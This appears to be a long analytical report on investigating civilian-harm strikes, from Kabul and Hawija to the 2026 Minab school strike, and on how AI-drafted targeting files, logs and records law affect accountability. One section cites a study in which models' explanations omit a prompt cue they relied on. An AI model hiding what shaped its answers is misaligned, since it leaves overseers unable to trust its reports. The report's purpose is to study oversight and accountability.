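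On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an attack on the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid group. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks. During that time the New York Times published security-camera footage from Ahmadi's office that showed him filling containers with water. The military had apparently mistaken containers like these for explosives.

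The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, though Said thought the child was easy to miss. The video could not establish whether anyone had noticed the child. In 2023 the Times published documents that the military had released after a lawsuit. They showed that analysts had reported within minutes of the strike that civilians might be dead, and about three hours later had assessed that at least three children had died. The military's public statements did not become accurate until long afterward.

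The Dutch had worse records to work with after their June 2015 airstrike on Hawija, Iraq. Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory there, and the explosives inside blew up, wrecking the surrounding area and killing at least 70 civilians. The planners had expected no civilian deaths, and the standard collateral damage method leaves out secondary explosions. In January 2025, a commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American intelligence and had too little information of its own to judge the risk. It also criticised how the defence ministry handled information after the strike.

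A Dutch commission can't compel the Pentagon to open its files, so the Dutch approval recorded trust in someone else's evidence. Soon after the commission reported, the ministry found video of the strike that it had believed was lost. Nobody has been able to establish exactly how many people died.

The most useful records in Kunduz and Kabul were a set of coordinates, a video, an analyst's first report, and footage from an office security camera, none of which were created to justify the strikes.

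### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that satellite images taken years before the attack showed walls separating the school from the military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but that the tool had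 no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets.

Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that the "target coding" still labelled the building as military when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the target to Central Command. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) described the school as on the lists of "verified targets". If that was the military's own label, it remained in use after any verification behind it was out of date.

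Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN in July that senior commanders had also bypassed more general warnings, in critical databases, that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

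These accounts describe two failures. Commanders never learned that the building had changed. If CNN's sources are right, they were warned that the data was old, which should have prompted a search for such changes. An investigator needs both records, because the analyst's note shows only what somebody in the military knew in 2019, while the warnings bear on what commanders knew in 2026.

In September, Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's inquiry from officials familiar with its findings. According to Chennamkulath, the failures they described were old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's report that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that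 no civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike. According to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this vetting on the first day of a campaign.

As of 26 November, O'Connor writes, the Pentagon had still not released the inquiry's findings. The military opened the inquiry in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and planned to interview everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, Michigan Public (2026) reported. An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted findings in April. In May the head of Central Command said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

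CNN's sources complained that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from them. They also said that nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. This defence is partly reasonable, since the agency would have been reviewing a mistake that began in its own target data, but it doesn't explain why the findings have stayed secret since April.

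Outsiders can still establish a good deal without the file. In September a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts considered the school the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the nearby compound. The US government rejected the report. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and those who aimed at the building could have believed it was a naval facility. A court would need the file and the interviews to find out who believed that and on what evidence.

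### What is known about AI's part in Minab

US forces used Maven during the opening strikes. According to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, specialist analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, and planners later draw target lists from the database. The military had classified the Minab building as a naval facility before the analyst's 2019 note, so a language model did not make the original mistake.

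Officials told Bloomberg that staff had relied too much on AI. In the one example Erfan relays, some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the site, and it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, but the article lists over-reliance on AI as only one of three failures.

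The public evidence does not show whether Claude or any other model put the school on the first day's list or affected its rank. It also does not show what the approving commander read. None of these accounts describes a language model writing any part of the school's target package or its legal basis.

Early in the inquiry, officials attributed the strike to human error. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, objects that separating human error from the software may be a mistake, because the software shapes how people process intelligence and make decisions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This fits the officials' account. However, if CNN's sources are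 right, commanders had a chance to verify the target and chose not to, and the software can't fully explain that choice.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. If a drafting tool had written the school's file from the official database alone, it would have missed the 2019 note, as the staff did. A tool that searched every intelligence system might have found it.

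### How machine drafting can mislead an investigator

Investigators normally treat a reason in a file as evidence that somebody held it. If a model wrote that two deaths at the workshop were "not excessive", and the judge advocate and the commander both skimmed the sentence, an investigator may wrongly conclude that they weighed the deaths. Interviews may not correct this error, because a commander who rereads the file beforehand may find the reasoning they wish they had done and sincerely remember doing it.

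A model can also remove doubts from the record. When reviewers examined the file on the 2017 Tabqa strikes, it still contained the analyst's warning, made before the strikes, that the evidence was "insufficient". But in the workshop file, the model has removed "probably" from the claim about launcher repairs. An investigator who finds no doubts in the file may conclude that nobody had any, which helps whoever signed it and is unfair to the intelligence analyst who wrote "probably".

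When every annotation uses the same fluent reasoning to compare harm and advantage, an investigator can't pick out the few strikes that worried a lawyer. With human drafts, an investigator could sometimes identify them by an unusually long paragraph or an awkward qualification.

If the captain tells investigators that the software chose the word "confirms", they can't pursue the question further unless they can examine the software, which may have changed by then. Maven had moved from Claude to other models by September, so an investigator looking that month into a draft from February would have found a different model.

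Human witnesses are not especially reliable either. A judge advocate who wrote forty annotations in one night may not remember the workshop, and anyone who fears punishment has a reason to remember the discussion as more careful than it was. A file written entirely by people can also contain reasons that nobody held, because people use stock phrases. Machine-drafted records should be compared with the records that tired staff actually leave.

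### How its history can help

Human staff work leaves few traces of how it was written. An officer changes "newest" to "recent", saves the document, and the earlier version is gone. A discussion at a desk leaves no record. Drafting software can keep a much better history if its owners set it up to.

Suppose the workshop tool recorded its own activity. The history might show that at 21:14 the search returned the imagery entry without its date, that the model wrote "recent imagery" a few seconds later, and that the captain opened the draft at 21:16 and forwarded it unchanged after four seconds. An investigator would know where the error began and that the captain had not introduced it. If the history also showed that the judge advocate opened the original entry at 21:40, the investigator would know that the date was on the screen before the commander approved the strike. Interviews alone might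 never establish these facts.

The investigator could also run an experiment that is impossible with a human author: restore the missing date and generate twenty new drafts with the same model and request. If nineteen describe the imagery as 14 months old, the search tool probably caused the false sentence. If most still call it recent, the model or the form is a likelier cause. The army could then search for other files missing the imagery date and warn the commanders concerned before the next strike, provided it didn't keep the result secret.

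A history of clicks can also mislead. Times and clicks are good evidence of what someone could have seen, but much weaker evidence of what that person understood. A captain who forwards a draft after four seconds would look careless, even if the captain had read a printed copy or spent twenty minutes discussing the workshop with the imagery analyst. Another officer who left the entry open for ten minutes while getting coffee would look diligent.

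Staff may also behave differently once they know that the software records them. Some will open every source because an inspector might check, and others will have awkward conversations where the software can't record them. A commander who fears what the records might show has a reason to want them deleted, and the people who decide how long to keep them may answer to that commander.

On balance, machine drafting makes the finished text worse evidence, so an army that stores only the signed file will leave investigators worse off than before. If the army also keeps the drafts, sources and edits, investigators can have much better evidence of how the text was produced, and will probably find it easier than before to establish what people knew and when. It may still be as hard as ever to establish why the commander approved the strike, because software can't record reasons that nobody expressed.

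### Why courts trust records made at the time

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. US courts generally exclude it because the person who made the statement may not be available for cross-examination. But the rules make exceptions for kinds of statements that are usually reliable, and two of these exceptions could apply to a strike file. Courts-martial use the Military Rules of Evidence, which follow the federal rules closely on these points.

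Rule 803(6) covers the records of a regular activity, often called business records, though the organisation need not be a business. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the events it describes. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and must make such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must testify to all this or certify it. The judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

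Courts generally accept routine records as evidence because the people who make them have fresh memories, a duty to be accurate, and usually no lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that a train driver, who had since died, gave two days after a crash. The Supreme Court refused to treat it as a regular business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains. A legal annotation is made before the strike, so it is better evidence than a statement made afterward. But the more an annotation serves to protect the people who sign it, the less it resembles a routine record.

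Rule 803(8), the hearsay exception for public records, can cover records of an office's own activities and of matters that officials observed under a legal duty to report. It can also cover findings from an official investigation, but only in a civil case or against the government in a criminal one. A prosecutor therefore couldn't use the Minab inquiry's findings against a commander under this exception, although the commander might be able to use them against the prosecution. In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), which concerned a Navy training crash, the Supreme Court held that the exception can cover an investigator's conclusions as well as facts, if the conclusions rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy.

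A machine's output fits awkwardly into the hearsay rules, because only a person can make a hearsay statement. How a court treats a machine-drafted statement such as "recent imagery confirms no civilian use" depends on what a party wants to prove with it.

| What a party wants to prove | How a US court would probably approach it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The imagery really was recent. | If an officer adopted the sentence, it is that officer's statement and needs a hearsay exception. If nobody did, the party has to show that the software is reliable. | The original entry has the date and contradicts the sentence. |
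| The commander believed that the imagery was recent. | The sentence is not hearsay for this purpose, because what matters is its effect on the reader. | Someone has to show that the commander read it. |
| The commander vouched for the sentence. | A prosecutor can offer it as a statement that the commander adopted by signing. | A signature may only authorise the strike. |
| The software produced the sentence at 21:14. | A witness or a certificate has to show that the system records such events accurately. | The army must still have the data. |

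The imagery analyst's entry is better evidence than the model's sentence for almost every purpose except finding out what the commander read. An army that keeps the target package but deletes the entries behind it would therefore lose the more useful evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal judges have considered a new rule for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to explain it. Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's opinion will help the court, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. A party might avoid these requirements by offering a program's conclusion on its own. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence if a human witness giving the same conclusion would have had to meet them. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

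The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, and the judges may change or drop it. The Justice Department had opposed publishing it. Critics worry that the rule would encourage parties to offer a program's conclusions without an expert the other side can question. Supporters argue that parties will offer such evidence anyway, and that a judge should at least have to ask whether it is reliable.

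If the government offered the model's draft to prove that the workshop was a military target, the draft would probably fail the test, because one source and an undated image are not sufficient facts. The rule would matter much less if the commander offered the same draft to explain an honest mistake, since the defence wouldn't be relying on the draft's accuracy. It is also unclear how the rule would treat a model's paragraph that a judge advocate had edited and initialled. The government could argue that the paragraph was the lawyer's opinion, and the defence could argue that it was still the model's if the lawyer had changed only a couple of words.

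### How international courts weigh documents

International judges rarely exclude a document just because it is hearsay. Article 69 of the Rome Statute lets the International Criminal Court rule on whether to admit evidence by considering factors such as how much it proves and whether admitting it would make the trial unfair. The judges then decide how much weight to give a document by looking at who made it, when and for what purpose, whether it is authentic, and whether other evidence supports it. A machine-drafted annotation could therefore be admitted fairly easily but given very little weight.

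The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, explained how it weighs evidence in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda. The court treated material prepared specially for the case, and material from a single source, with caution. It preferred evidence produced at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge of them, and gave particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representatives acknowledged facts unfavourable to that state.

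By this standard, the 2019 note about Minab would be strong evidence against the United States. An analyst with direct knowledge of the imagery wrote it years before any dispute, and it contradicted the military's classification of the site. The workshop's legal annotation would carry less weight because it favours the state that produced it and because, if a model drafted it, the drafter had no direct knowledge of the facts.

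These preferences help little if a state refuses to produce the document. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), two British destroyers had struck mines while passing through Albanian waters. The judges asked for the Navy's orders for the passage, and Britain withheld them, citing naval secrecy. The judges declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events supported. They were more willing to infer facts against Albania, because it controlled the waters where the mines lay and Britain could not collect direct proof there. In a dispute over a strike file, the attacker controls the documents, so the victims would have to persuade a court to extend its reasoning about control of territory to control of databases.

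## What would a file have to preserve to show who decided what?

Even a government that wants to cooperate with an investigation can produce only what its software kept. For a machine-drafted file, the software should keep a provenance record, which shows where each part of the text came from and who changed or accepted it. This record should contain what an investigator would need to know after the workshop strike, even if the law requires an army to keep less.

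| Question | What the army needs to keep | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the staff ask for? | The user's prompt and the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions to the model), exactly as sent | The difference between "is this strike lawful?" and "write the legal basis for this strike" |
| What evidence did the model receive? | Each retrieved entry as it reached the model, and the dated original in the database | Whether the search tool dropped the date or the model ignored it |
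| Which software wrote the text? | The model's name, exact version and settings | The chance to test the same model and find other files with the same fault |
| What else did it write? | Every draft, including the rejected ones | Whether somebody kept asking until the answer suited |
| Who changed the words? | Each human edit, with its author and time | Whether a person or the model removed "probably" |
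| What could each person see? | Warnings shown and dismissed, pages and sources opened, and for how long | A way to test the claim "nobody told me" |
| What did the commander approve? | The name, the time and the exact version approved | Whether someone corrected the file after the strike |

Some proposals for military logs could miss the workshop error. Solomon's policy memo, *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, suggests that when a model helps with crisis or strategic planning, a senior official should approve its output and log the prompt, the output and a brief justification. An investigator with that log would learn that the model wrote "recent imagery" but might not learn that the search tool had already dropped the date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and asks developers to log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.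 That influence is hard to log because software can record that the imagery entry was in the model's input, but not how much the entry contributed to a particular sentence.

Rejected options are easy to leave out because an approval form has no box for them. *Brain API* (2026) compares two kinds of record using six questions that an auditor might ask about an automated decision. An auditor could answer two of them from an ordinary log of approvals and refusals, and all six from a full record of the decision. The developers designed the full record and chose the questions, so this result is to be expected. But two of the four questions that an auditor could not answer from the ordinary log were about alternatives, and a signed target package also lacks a record of those.

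### Drafts that nobody kept

Suppose the judge advocate asks the model for a legal basis, and the first draft concludes that one source and an old picture do not establish a military objective. The judge advocate asks for more drafts, and the fourth, which finds the strike lawful, goes into the file. If the army keeps only the final text, a reader cannot tell whether the model would have reached that conclusion every time.

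If each draft has a probability p of finding the strike lawful, and the drafts are independent, then:

chance of at least one favourable draft in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If only one in five of a model's drafts supports the strike's legality, ten attempts will produce at least one favourable draft about 89% of the time.

Models do vary like this on close legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested three leading models on 500 disputes that had split US appeals judges, putting each dispute to each model 20 times. The winning side changed at least once on 10.6% to 50.4% of the questions, depending on the model. A legal expert then compared pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. A reviewer who sees only the favourable draft therefore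 can't expect to find a mistake in it.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when researchers used a model to judge which of two other models had answered better, 21.2% of its individual verdicts changed on an identical rerun. The researchers had picked two closely matched models, so the figure would probably be lower for easy comparisons, but judging the proportionality of a strike near a clinic is hard.

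Officers can also change the wording of the request or switch models. Researchers who use models to label data may be tempted to do the same, and *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that they could manufacture a false finding in 94.4% of cases by choosing among models and prompts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that the chosen setup may then look reproducible. An investigator who reran only the judge advocate's last prompt might get "lawful" every time and conclude that the model had consistently supported the strike.

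People usually ask for another draft because they want a shorter or clearer paragraph, but a judge advocate could also keep asking until a draft finds the strike lawful. The file would have to preserve the rejected drafts to show which happened. If every draft found the strike lawful, the judge advocate was choosing between wordings.

If the file doesn't record who contributed what, neither software nor memory can reliably supply it later. According to *Humanly* (2026), programs that detect AI writing from the finished text cannot distinguish a human draft polished by a model from a model's draft polished by a human. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence on each, sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later who had produced what. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence,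 the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower than when the person had done both. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered.

### Why running the request again may not work

An army that saves only the prompt and the model's version often can't regenerate the same text when someone asks for it, even if its staff are honest.

One reason is that a model is normally set to pick each token partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, which ought to give the same text every time. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a model given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992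 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause was mainly the other users, because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that difference can determine which one is chosen, and everything afterwards may change. The wording of the workshop draft could therefore depend on how many other officers were using the tool at 21:14. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, does not help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the sampling but not the rounding.

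Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9%, because a tiny early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

Engineers can fix much of this. When Thinking Machines Lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for running models on servers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports exact matches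 across three generations of Nvidia chips for the calculations that make up most of a model's work.

Cooper and colleagues also found that one model's software put the current date into the system prompt, so runs on either side of midnight received different instructions. That alone could change the outputs on up to 37.6% of prompts, and the changes looked like a hardware fault. An army that saves the template of its system prompt, but not the text the model received, could also mistake a change of date for a hardware fault.

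None of these fixes helps if the model has changed or is no longer available. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, can at best record the name of the model that made an edit, which is a weak guarantee that a model with that name today is the same one. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four commercial models in September 2025 for bias in decisions about funding start-ups. A year later, the providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had kept its name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. Facchini could not establish why, partly because the 2025 data did not include which model had actually answered each request.

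A request that names one model may be answered by another. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and Facchini found this disclosed in a changelog but not in the model's responses. A log therefore needs to record both the model name that the tool requested and the version that replied. Test results can also go out of date within weeks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that several scores for leading models on a test of applying rules did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompts and test software.

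Providers could make model versions verifiable. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the company is running the model described in its safety report. But Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available.

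These studies examined public services. On a classified network, the Pentagon may be able to freeze a model for longer, but Maven still changed suppliers within months. The safest course is to save the drafts themselves, so nobody has to regenerate them. Rerunning the request with the missing date restored can still help find the cause of the error. That test needs the same model, but its output doesn't have to match the original draft word for word, because the evidence is how often "recent" appears.

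### Asking the model why

The model's own explanation for writing "recent" could be incomplete, whether it came with the draft or in reply to an investigator's question, because such explanations often omit what influenced the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tested small models on mathematics problems with a cue in the prompt that they were not supposed to use. When a second model picked the best of several responses, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 90.3%, which suggests that more of the chosen responses relied on the cue. Only 2.2% of them acknowledged it, down from 3%.

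Larger models may do better. An army should keep any reasoning text its model produces, because it might contain a doubt, such as "this entry has no date", that never reached the draft. But even a perfectly accurate explanation would show only how the software arrived at "not excessive". It would not show why the commander accepted two deaths, because the commander may have had other reasons or none.

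### Building a record that people can trust

A record is of little use after a bad strike if the staff could have rewritten it unnoticed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter old ones. Cryptographic hashes make tampering visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single letter produces a completely different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, someone who alters one entry also has to recalculate the hashes in every later entry.

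A person who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every later hash. To make such changes detectable, the army should send the latest hash every few minutes to somebody outside the command, such as an inspector general, whose copy would no longer match the altered log. This would reveal later changes to the record, but not errors in the original entries. If the search tool drops a date, the entry will lack that date and its hash will still match.

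Links from each sentence to its source would let a reviewer click on "recent imagery" and see the analyst's entry. Ordinary tracked changes cover edits by people, but a model may rewrite a whole paragraph at once. Xiao built Reactant to record such rewrites. The writer puts a request beside the passage, and the software stores the exact request, the text before and after, the available details of the model, and hashes of the files it used. The model must also list which new words replaced which old ones, and the software checks that these changes turn the old text into the new one.

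As Xiao acknowledges, that mechanical check does not show that the model understood the request or that the new text is correct. The software can also detect that someone changed the document outside the system, but not who did it or why. An officer who copies a paragraph into another program, edits it there and pastes it back leaves a gap in the history.

Several contractors' systems may contribute to one target package, so their records need a common format. The World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, published one called PROV in 2013. It describes entities (an imagery entry or a draft), activities (a search or an edit), agents (people, organisations or software) and the relations between them. In PROV's terms, the workshop draft derives from the imagery entry, and the model produced the draft on behalf of the captain. An investigator can follow these links from the approved sentence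 back to the photograph, whichever company's software handled each step. "On behalf of" is a useful label, but it does not settle who is legally responsible.

### The record for the workshop file

A complete record for the sentence about imagery could be short. In this version, each entry also has a hash and a link to the full text.

| Time | Person or software | What happened | Effect on "recent imagery" |
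|---|---|---|---|
| 21:13:50 | Captain | Asks for a target summary and legal basis. The log holds the full request and system prompt. | None |
| 21:14:02 | Search tool | Finds the imagery entry, dated 14 months ago. Passes on the remark "newest imagery shows no civilian use" without the date. | Removes the date |
| 21:14:09 | Model, exact version on file, temperature 0.2 | Writes draft 1. Nobody requests another. | Introduces the phrase |
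| 21:16:10 | Captain | Opens draft 1. Dismisses the warning "one source has no date" after two seconds. | None |
| 21:16:14 | Captain | Forwards draft 1 unchanged. | Lets it stand |
| 21:40:05 | Judge advocate | Opens the original imagery entry, with its date on the screen, for 50 seconds. | None |
| 21:43:30 | Judge advocate | Changes "will kill no more than two civilians" to "is expected to kill two civilians". Initials version 2. | Lets it stand |
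| 21:55:00 | Commander | Opens version 2 for three minutes. Opens no sources. | None |
| 21:58:00 | Commander | Approves version 2. | Lets it stand |

The search tool removed the date, the model then introduced the phrase, and three people let it stand. Without the log, all three could say they had relied on the draft. The log would give an investigator different questions for each of them, because it shows that the captain had a vague warning, the judge advocate had the date on the screen, and the commander had neither but had three minutes to ask questions.

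The judge advocate looks worst, perhaps unfairly. The edit at 21:43 is good evidence that the judge advocate read the sentence about deaths carefully, but he or she may have opened the imagery entry only to check the distance to the clinic. Or the judge advocate may have told the commander in the corridor at 21:50 that the picture was old, in which case the commander knew more and the judge advocate did more than the log shows.

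The log also doesn't show whether the commander weighed two deaths against several weeks of launcher repairs. If the commander had to write down reasons before opening the draft, the log's timestamps would at least show that the reasons came first. An investigator would still have to judge whether they were the commander's real reasons.

### What the record would cost

Storing the text costs little, because it would fit on a few hard drives. Stanley's figure for Maven's top-secret network was nearly two billion tokens a day. At roughly four bytes of English per token, that is 8 gigabytes a day, or about 15 terabytes over five years, the minimum time Solomon would keep such logs. Satellite images and drone video take up far more space, but the log needs only a link and a hash for each, as long as nobody deletes the originals. A copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two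 terabytes. Getting the supplier's permission to keep that copy and maintaining hardware that can run it are harder than storing it.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. A log that combines intelligence sources, prompts and drafts has to be at least as secret as its most sensitive entry, so many investigators could not open it. An army could keep names, times and hashes in a separate, less secret layer, which would be enough to show that the captain forwarded the draft after four seconds. Even that layer would reveal something about how the force works. The full log would be a valuable target for spies because the officers' questions would reveal what they did not know. Solomon's proposal for one central, encrypted log would make audits easier, but a single break-in could expose everything in it.

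If the supplier runs the model or stores the logs, its staff may be able to see the prompts, and investigators may depend on a company with its own reputation to protect. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that the state control the layer between the model and the decision, including the logs, although the paper withholds its technical details as trade secrets. The state would still need some information from the supplier, such as changes to safety filters, and should make providing it a term of the contract. Facchini found that in both cases where a comparison was possible, providers gave three months' notice of a model's retirement after stating a policy of six months. Anthropic has said it will preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but this would help an investigator only if they had a right of access to the weights.

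In an urgent strike, software can record searches, drafts and clicks without noticeably delaying anyone, but written explanations take time. The Cove suggests a review record after each strike based on an AI recommendation, naming the model, its confidence, the checks that staff made and any warning about the data. Writing this record afterwards is sensible when a launcher is about to fire. But staff will then know how the strike turned out, so the record should distinguish entries the software made at the time from those staff added later.

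The drawback of logging that is hardest to measure is that it can discourage officers from asking questions. An officer might want to ask the model for the weakest point in the case for striking the workshop, and the answer could well include the age of the picture. If the army keeps the exchange for years, and an unfavourable answer might later count as a warning to the commander, the officer has a reason not to ask. Leaving exploratory questions out of the log would remove that reason, but it would also let a less scrupulous officer regenerate the legal basis without a record until it suited, then paste the result into the file.

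It would be better to keep all queries but restrict who can read them. Superiors should not be able to browse them for performance reviews, but investigators could open them after a report of civilian deaths. Some officers would still be reluctant to be seen asking for a file's weakest point, so the tool could run that query automatically on every file.

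## Which laws and military rules require such records?

An American officer who deletes drafts of the workshop file may already be breaking the law, depending on which drafts they are and who has seen them. The Federal Records Act defines a record as recorded information, in any form, that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or ought to keep, as evidence of its decisions and activities. Agencies must also document their decisions well enough to protect the rights of the government and of people their actions directly affect. The Pentagon's records instruction, DoDI 5015.02, applies these duties throughout the department, including the regional commands that run wars. Classifying a document limits who may read it but does not permit anyone to destroy it.

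### Prompts and discarded drafts

The signed workshop file is clearly a record, and so is the imagery analyst's entry. For preliminary drafts and rough notes, the National Archives' regulations set two conditions. An agency must keep such material if somebody made it available to employees other than its creator for an official purpose such as approval or comment, and if it contains unique information that helps to explain a decision. For the workshop, the results might be these:

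| Item | Did anyone but its creator see it? | Does it help to explain the decision? | Is it a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version that the commander approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The draft that the captain forwarded | Yes | Yes, because it shows what the judge advocate changed | Probably |
| A draft finding the strike unlawful, which the judge advocate discarded | Only if the model counts as its creator | Yes | Disputable |
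| The captain's prompt | Not unless a colleague opened it | Yes, if it asked for a justification and not an assessment | Doubtful |

Whether the army must keep the discarded draft depends on who counts as its "creator", which nobody had to think about when people wrote all the drafts. If the judge advocate is the creator, he or she may delete the draft because no other employee saw it. If the model is the creator, the army has to keep the draft, because the judge advocate is then an employee other than the creator who read it for an official purpose. Most lawyers would probably call the judge advocate the creator, because the regulation seems to assume a human one. But the law then treats the judge advocate as having written a legal opinion against the strike that he or she may not have agreed with or even finished reading.

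Even when a draft counts as a record, an agency may not have to keep it for long. The National Archives lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, which are steps towards a later document, once that document is finished and nobody needs them for business. This does not apply to material that provides evidence of decision-making. Whether the discarded draft is kept therefore depends on whether the records officer sees it as a rough copy or as a rejected legal opinion.

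The rules are clearer for messages between people. If the captain asks a lawyer about the workshop over chat, the question is an electronic message, and many agencies keep ordinary employees' messages for seven years. Federal law defines electronic messages as communication between individuals, so the same question typed to a model is probably not one.

Enforcement is weak. The Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) that private citizens can't sue under the Act to recover records that an official has removed. In 2012 ProPublica and the Seattle Times reported that dozens of Army units had lost or deleted field records from Iraq and Afghanistan that they were legally required to keep, which left some veterans unable to prove where they had fought.

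### Duties that start with a report of harm

Other rules require the military to investigate. DoDD 2311.01, the directive on the law of war, requires personnel to report possible violations and commanders to pass the reports up the chain of command and start an investigation. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official index of directives, still listed the July 2020 version of this directive in August 2026. DoDI 3000.17, issued in December 2023, covers civilian harm more broadly, so a command may have to assess a report of deaths even if nobody suspects a crime.

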